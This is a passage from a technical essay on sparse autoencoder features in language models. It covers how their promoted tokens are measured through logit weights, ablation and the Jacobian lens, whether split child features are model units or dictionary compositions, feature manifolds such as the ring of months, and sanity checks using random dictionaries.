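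This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "enlarged" in one prompt must help to copy some other word in the next, and no fixed list of tokens can describe what it does. The selection method also favoured such features, since it required them to be active whatever the answer was.

Features with varied effects can still be important. Nine features in the TopK SAE qualified for the labelling task. On questions the model had answered correctly, removing all nine reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

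All three SAEs had the same width, so the experiment didn't test splitting. A child feature might have a more consistent effect than its parent, because it fires in a narrower range of contexts and later layers may process those contexts similarly. Applying the same method to matched parent and child features from SAEs of different widths could test this. Both features would have to be compared on the tokens where the child fires, because otherwise the parent's effects might look more varied only because its contexts are more varied.

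### Can both ablation studies be right?

Liu and Deng found that removing a feature reliably affects the token at the top of its list, while Hoang and colleagues found that almost no features have a consistent effect. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Liu and Deng chose features with coherent lists and looked at one token on one favourable text. Hoang and colleagues chose features by task and compared the changes to the whole vocabulary across many texts.

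A feature can easily pass a test of its top token even if its effects on the logits have a low average cosine similarity between contexts. Suppose a feature always raises the logits of the same 20 tokens by 20 units, and the later layers also change each of the vocabulary's 256,000 logits by a random amount that varies between contexts, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The 20 tokens would stand out every time, but the average cosine similarity would be only 0.03, because the small changes to all 256,000 logits together outweigh the large changes to 20. Even if the feature raised the logits of 2,000 tokens by 20 units, the similarity would be 0.76, still below 0.80.

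Real changes are not independent from token to token, so the example shows only that a low similarity doesn't rule out a stable set of promoted tokens. For the copying features, the important tokens should change from one context to another. For the fact-related features, one would have to check whether the same tokens rank highest in each context.

This similarity would tend to be lower for features that promote fewer tokens, as would correlations between whole lists of logit weights. A child feature with narrow predictions could therefore seem less consistent than its parent, even if those predictions were perfectly stable.

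### Does running the model give a better description?

Experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues allow a more practical comparison between the direct and total effects. The researchers described features from their logit weights, and they also turned each feature up on 32 random passages and recorded the average change in every token's logit. GPT-4o mini then wrote a description from the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

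For the residual stream SAEs of Gemma-2 2B, the judge model matched descriptions based on the total effect to text from the boosted model 54.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on logit weights. The two scores are within each other's margin of error, so neither method had a clear advantage. Averaging over unrelated passages may have removed much of the effect that depends on context. Combining descriptions of inputs and outputs worked best.

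The descriptions based on logit weights did worse in early layers than in later ones. The best output scores were 45–50% for MLP features and about 66% for residual stream features.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. Among descriptions that had passed tests of both input and output, 41% of pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In 23%, the input and output descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. In another 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the texts did. If this last pattern also occurs among the children of a split, a child can fire in a very specific context but promote a fairly general set of tokens.

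### The Jacobian lens

Setting every $A_m$ in the earlier product to zero leaves only the direct path. The Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead estimates how the later layers typically respond. As *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes it, the lens measures how a small change to the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final residual vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$:

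$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t'\ge t}{\text{mean}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{L,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

*Silent Alarm* averages over 100 ordinary prompts. To apply the idea to an SAE feature, one would replace $W_U\mathbf{d}$ with $W_U J_\ell\mathbf{d}$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this gives the ordinary logit weights. For the early "primary" feature, the new list might include "school" if the later layers usually make that connection.

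The tuned lens, an earlier method, also uses one matrix per layer, but researchers fit it to reproduce the model's final predictions. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues object that this captures correlations rather than causes. When a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the Jacobian lens instead comes from how the model responds to small changes.

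The average is useful only if a feature does roughly the same thing in most contexts. If a feature raises a token's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero. A copying feature would raise so many different words across contexts that none would stand out in the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* partly addresses this by grouping each layer's activations into eight clusters and calculating a separate average for each. To study splitting, one could average over only the tokens where the child fires and use the resulting matrix for both child and parent.

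Another difficulty is that the linear approximation holds only near the activation where it is calculated, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes. Removing a strongly active feature is a large change. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10, and a later neuron responds to it only when that activation is at least 8. The linear estimate would extend the neuron's response all the way down to zero, and so would overstate the neuron's part in the effect of removing the feature.

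The result also covers more than the next token, because the average includes later positions. *Silent Alarm* describes it as content that the model could put into words later. Comparing next-token predictions would require keeping only the terms with $t'=t$.

The lens seems most useful in the middle of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the lens is most informative in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. This range covers much of the region where ordinary logit weights are unreliable, but not the earliest layers. The survey also notes that the lens works with single tokens, although many concepts take several to express.

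### Reading a child's token list at different depths

In early layers, a child's token list is poor evidence of what the child predicts. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, as Gemma does, the list may just contain the words on which the child fires, which one can check by comparing it with the child's most activating tokens. If the model has separate matrices, as Llama-3.1-8B does, the list will often be incoherent. In either case, one has to ablate the child to learn what it predicts.

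In the middle layers, a coherent list suggests tokens worth testing, but it doesn't show how many tokens the child promotes. Later layers process each child's contribution, so the similarity between two children's lists may not match the similarity between the predictions they lead to. A child with an incoherent list may still direct attention or help with copying. Ablations of parent and child should cover several of the child's contexts, because a single strong example can hide how much the effect varies.

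In roughly the last third of the model, a narrower list of top tokens is reasonable evidence that a child feature's predictions have narrowed, although ablation is still a sensible check. The predictions of the "C" and "cu" features can be read most directly from their logit weights, because these features come from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. The San Francisco features come from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, so we would learn little about how their predictions changed by comparing their logit weights without ablation.

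## Do the finer predictions belong to the model or to the dictionary?

The finer features usually reflect real patterns in the model's activations, but the boundaries between them depend heavily on the dictionary. A narrow list of promoted tokens doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for a child feature, because the sum of two broad features can produce an equally narrow list.

Take the feature that fires on "the" in machine learning papers. There are three main accounts of what it could be:

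- It could be a unit of the model. The model would have learned a pattern of activations for this particular case, and the promoted tokens could be whatever training found useful there.
- It could be a composition. The model would represent "the" and "machine learning" separately, and the SAE would have merged them into one direction. The child's logit weights would then be the sum of its components' weights.
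- It could be a piece of a larger structure. The model would represent many related contexts as points in a space of several dimensions, perhaps along a curve, and the SAE would have covered that space with single directions. Neighbouring children would then promote overlapping sets of tokens.

### How a sum can look narrow

Logit weights are linear in the decoder direction. If a child's direction is $\alpha\mathbf{d}_1+\beta\mathbf{d}_2$, its weight for token $k$ is $\alpha v_{1k}+\beta v_{2k}$, apart from a constant that softmax ignores. With invented numbers, the contributions to three logits might look like this:

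| Token | "the" | Machine learning | Sum | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dataset | 2 | 2 | 4 | 55 |
| kitchen | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.4 |
| learns | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose "the" promotes 5,000 nouns and adjectives, and the topic promotes 300 tokens, 100 of which are also on the first list. Those 100 tokens get both boosts, so they rank highest when the two effects are added. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the sum behaves somewhat like a logical "and", although the model need not represent the combination anywhere.

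But a sum can only add to "dataset" what its two components add, and it necessarily promotes "kitchen" too. A separate unit could add 6 to "dataset" and nothing to "kitchen".

The best-documented families seem to differ in how well a sum of more general features explains their predictions. The base64 feature that fires on digits has nearly the same logit weights as the one that fires on letters, except that its weights for digits are lower. Presumably the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits in all kinds of text, so a general feature for single-digit tokens would also lower the weights for digits. Adding that feature to a general base64 feature would give roughly the observed weights.

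The many " P" features are harder to explain this way. A topic feature that promoted "attern" to complete " Pattern" would do so throughout texts on that topic, not only after " P". Similarly, a separate physics feature would promote "Lagrangian" after every word.

### A test for sums

*Interpretability as Compression* proposes a related requirement for explanations, independent additivity: one should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their explanations. To apply the idea to a split, one can check how much of the child's prediction its simpler components already account for:

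1. Choose a few likely components before looking at the child's promoted tokens. Good candidates are features from a narrower dictionary that fire on most of the child's tokens.
2. Find the combination of their decoder directions that comes closest to the child's, and call the leftover $\mathbf{r}$, so that $\mathbf{d}_{\text{child}}=\alpha\mathbf{d}_1+\beta\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{r}$.
3. Compute the logit weights of each part. If the child's distinctive tokens get their weights from the components, a composition explains the narrow prediction. If the weights come from $\mathbf{r}$, it doesn't.
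4. Repeat with unrelated components. In a space of 512 neurons, 512 independent directions can rebuild any child perfectly, so a good fit means little unless it needs only a few components and unrelated ones do much worse.

The leftover's effect on the logits depends on its direction as well as its size. A short $\mathbf{r}$ could still point along the unembedding row of one important token, and a long one could lie in the hundreds of dimensions that don't affect the logits.

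In a deeper model, later layers could respond to the combination of two components even if the SAE's direction is exactly their sum. A full test would therefore also add the components to the activations separately and together, and check whether the joint effect on the logits equals the sum of the separate effects. Layer norm makes most effects slightly non-additive, so this check needs unrelated pairs for comparison too. Nobody appears to have published such a test for split features.

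### The case for units

The main evidence that features belong to the model is that the tokens they promote match the contexts in which they fire. SAE training doesn't reward this match, and it was missing in the transformer with shuffled weights. Few of that transformer's features were interpretable except those for single tokens, which are expected because even shuffled weights give each token its own vector.

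This is good evidence that the SAE's directions are related to the model's computation, but it doesn't show whether a direction is a single unit in the model or a sum of several. If the directions for "the" and "machine learning" each promote sensible tokens, their sum will too, and it will fire in the right contexts.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. They thought finding similar features in two separately trained transformers suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model. But if both transformers learned "the" and "machine learning" separately, two SAEs under the same pressure for sparsity could merge them in the same way.

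They also chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself couldn't access from its activations. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model could probably detect whatever the SAE can. The model could therefore plausibly use the finer features, but this doesn't show that it does.

### Blue squares and Albert Einstein

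The argument for compositions starts from the training objective. *Interpretability as Compression* considers two features, A and B, and an SAE that can add a third feature for when both are present. The third feature's direction is the sum of the first two directions, so adding it leaves the reconstruction equally good. When A and B occur together, one feature is then active instead of two, so the SAE is always sparser on average.

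The paper compares this with description length, the number of bits needed to communicate which features are active. If A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, the formulas give:

| | Average active features | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.20 | 0.94 bits |
| With a third feature, A and B independent | 0.19 | 0.95 bits |
| With a third feature, both present on 8% of tokens | 0.12 | 0.69 bits |

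When A and B are independent, the third feature makes the dictionary sparser but the description longer. It shortens the description only if A and B often occur together. The same work trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had features resembling whole digits, while the SAE with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, which many digits can share.

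Description length is a sensible way to choose between dictionaries, but it measures how concise a description is, not what the model uses. A model could have a dedicated mechanism for a rare combination that a concise description would leave out.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for compositions in a real dictionary. They illustrate the idea with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent these with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one needs to be active at a time.

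They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to take such combinations apart. This "meta-SAE" treats each feature's direction as a data point and approximates it with a few parts. For a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 49,152 features, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 parts, about four of which were active per feature. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

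GPT-4o mini could identify the original feature's description from its parts 73% of the time when choosing from five options, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced each part with its nearest equivalent from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

If the Einstein feature is a sum, its logit weights are too. It could then promote scientific terms, German names and words starting with E even if the model makes no special prediction for Einstein.

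However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A child may still be a unit if most of its distinctive tokens come from the other 45%.

More importantly, features that are real units of the model would also decompose to some extent. In the idealised family of eight children with pairwise cosines of 0.5, the parent's direction accounts for 56% of each child's squared length, even though the example treats every child as a real feature. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that ideal features form tight clusters, which would produce the same kind of overlap. A meta-SAE can find what the members of a cluster share, but this doesn't show that the model builds them from shared parts.

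### Which features are new?

Some features in a wider dictionary are not refinements of old ones. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added the features of a 1,536-feature SAE for GPT-2 Small, one at a time, to a 768-feature SAE for the same activations. Adding a feature should improve the reconstruction if it carries new information, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

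They divided the features by their highest decoder cosine with any feature in the smaller SAE:

| Highest cosine | Features | Improved the reconstruction | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the new features fires on "make sure". The most similar feature in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE reconstructed activations especially poorly where the "make sure" feature was active, so it did not capture this information at all.

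Swapping the features above the cutoff in for their relatives in the smaller SAE usually reduced the number of active features but made the reconstruction slightly worse. The main benefit of these features therefore seems to be sparsity, as the composition account predicts. Leask and colleagues also found that some of them closely resembled several features in the smaller SAE, as a blue-square feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

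Between two SAEs of the same width, 94% of features had a counterpart above the cutoff, so these features are reproducible across runs. This is compatible with all three accounts, because the same data and penalty could also produce the same compositions each time.

### Months on a ring

Some families don't divide naturally into separate concepts. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. Each SAE feature represents a single direction, so the SAE needs several features to cover the ring.

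A simplified calculation shows what this would do to their predictions. Suppose every month's activation is a shared "month" direction plus a point on a ring, with the months evenly spaced, and suppose the logits depend on the ring directly. A feature aimed at angle $\theta$ then contributes to the logit of month $k$, which lies at angle $\theta_k$,

$$A + B\cos(\theta-\theta_k)$$

The parent averages over the whole ring, so the cosines cancel and every month gets $A$. With $A=2$ and $B=4$, a child aimed at June gives June a value of 6, May and July about 5.5, April and August 4, and December −2. The first split therefore narrows the prediction from all months to a season. Adding more children between June and July would change where each list is centred but wouldn't narrow any of them.

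Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, which has no subtypes to discover. Wider SAEs still reached lower loss by covering the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc. The loss kept falling until dozens of features covered the circle, and on some higher-dimensional spheres it kept falling up to at least 10,000 features. If real models contain many such structures, a wide dictionary could use most of its features on a few common ones and miss rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million.

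The same work contains the best argument against this worry. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real features vary in strength, the SAEs learned only about two features per dimension, one for each end of an axis. On a ring of months, this would give a few broad features that have to combine to predict June. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found few near-duplicate features, and in the SAE they examined more closely, one member of each near-duplicate pair never fired. They left open how often real SAEs cut up continuous structures.

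Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that splitting is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a structure fills out part of a $d$-dimensional space, its points have length $t$, and the SAE may use at most $k$ features for it at a time. If $k$ is less than $d$, then reaching an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

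features, where $C$ is a constant. With one active feature, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum in two dimensions and quadruples it in three. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ features are enough.

The effect also appeared in TopK SAEs trained on artificial data. Lowering the number of active features from 64 to 32 raised the number of features that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional structure from about 32 to 647, but the number for a 4-dimensional structure stayed near eight. The dictionary's sparsity setting can therefore change how many child features a family has while the underlying structure stays the same.

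Their alternative replaces single directions with groups of directions that switch on together. In Mistral-7B, one group contained the complete ring of months, while a standard SAE spread the months mainly over twelve features. When they removed the group's part of the layer 8 activation on prompts that called for a month, the total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding the group's typical direction to the activation on other prompts raised that total from 5.6% to 78.7%, whereas adding random directions or the weekday group's direction left it below 9%.

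The model's general prediction of "a month" can be traced to a single group. Moving the activation around the ring also changed the probabilities of particular months. A fixed list of promoted tokens would not adequately describe a group like this, because the tokens it promotes depend on the activation's position within the group.

With grouping, replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with the reconstruction preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6% for ordinary SAEs. Descriptions of the groups were also less accurate. A group can also contain separate concepts. One GPT-2 group covers days, months, years and seasons in distinct regions, and a cluster of separate units would look the same.

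Weekdays show how the accounts can overlap. In a discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask reported that one weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE for GPT-2 became a separate feature for each day in the 49,152-feature SAE. The weekday feature lay close to the average of the day features, as the averaging argument predicts. But the wider SAE also had features that each covered several days, so the split wasn't simply into seven single-day features.

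### Do the distinctions matter to the output?

If the model uses the finer distinctions, an SAE trained to preserve the model's output should keep them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained such end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 Small at layer 6. A second version also had to reproduce the activations of the later layers, so that the model would reach its output by a similar route. They compared three SAEs that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

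| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed at least about twice as many active features. Its features were also more tightly clustered. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher than in the output-trained SAE and 0.04 higher than in the version that also matched later layers. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that the output-trained SAEs split features less. If so, some of the fine distinctions in a standard SAE help reconstruct the activations but hardly affect the predictions.

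The comparison is indirect because nobody matched parent features to their children, and similar directions are only a rough sign of splitting. The features trained on output alone were also not robust across random seeds, so they can't all be the model's own units either. Because their training objective includes the output, a match between a feature's context and the tokens it promotes is no longer independent evidence.

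SAEs used ten or more features for the two possible orders of names in GPT-2 Small, which also raises doubts about fine distinctions. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda changed the random seed and the training data to check whether this over-splitting was overfitting. The features remained more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The researchers allow that the two-way distinction may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activations. A family of features can therefore be fairly stable even if no one can identify what its members mean.

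Menon and colleagues (2025) distinguished more directly between when a feature fires and what effect it has, using models trained on formal languages. Their SAEs found features that matched parts of speech, but changing those features did not affect the model's output. Features that did affect the output appeared only when the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded such effects. A child feature that fires only on one kind of noun could likewise have no effect on the next token.

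### Can a random dictionary do as well?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on learning the right features. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions with random parts:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
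- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features fire stay random, and the SAE learns the thresholds and the decoder.

On a test of how well a written description predicts when a feature fires, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the other results were:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
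|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. An experiment on artificial data supports this conclusion. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones.

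*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives another reason for caution about concept detection. It builds a dictionary from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 3-4B, without training, and this dictionary keeps 92–100% of a trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

The trained SAEs were still better in many of the comparisons. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, they explained significantly more variance than the random versions in all 30 tests. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 and at changing facts in 20 of 30. Each version had only three training runs, so a gap that isn't significant could still be real.

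The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary almost certainly can't match the direction of a given true feature exactly. But one of its directions can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, within the 0.5 to 0.7 that Plascencia typically found for ordinary SAEs on artificial data.

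Makelov and colleagues had earlier used a frozen decoder as a control on the task with two names. SAEs trained on that task were much better than the frozen versions at changing the model's answer by editing a few features, but SAEs trained on general web text did only about as well as the frozen ones. Training can find useful directions, but training on general web text may not find those that matter for a particular task.

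Korznikov and colleagues reject the possible defense of SAEs that features need only be meaningful in small groups. They argue that individual features have to mean something because researchers label and steer them individually. They also tested groups of five features at detecting concepts, and the best random version was only 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points behind the trained one. They present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

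None of these tests measures which tokens a feature promotes. A frozen decoder direction is random, so it will usually promote unrelated tokens, however well a description captures when the feature fires. To find out whether trained features predict better, one could repeat the test in which Claude judged promoted tokens, this time using a frozen-decoder SAE. A frozen-encoder SAE would be a harder control to beat, because its decoder still learns what the activations have in common when a feature fires. The feature's promoted tokens might therefore fit the context even though its encoder direction is random.
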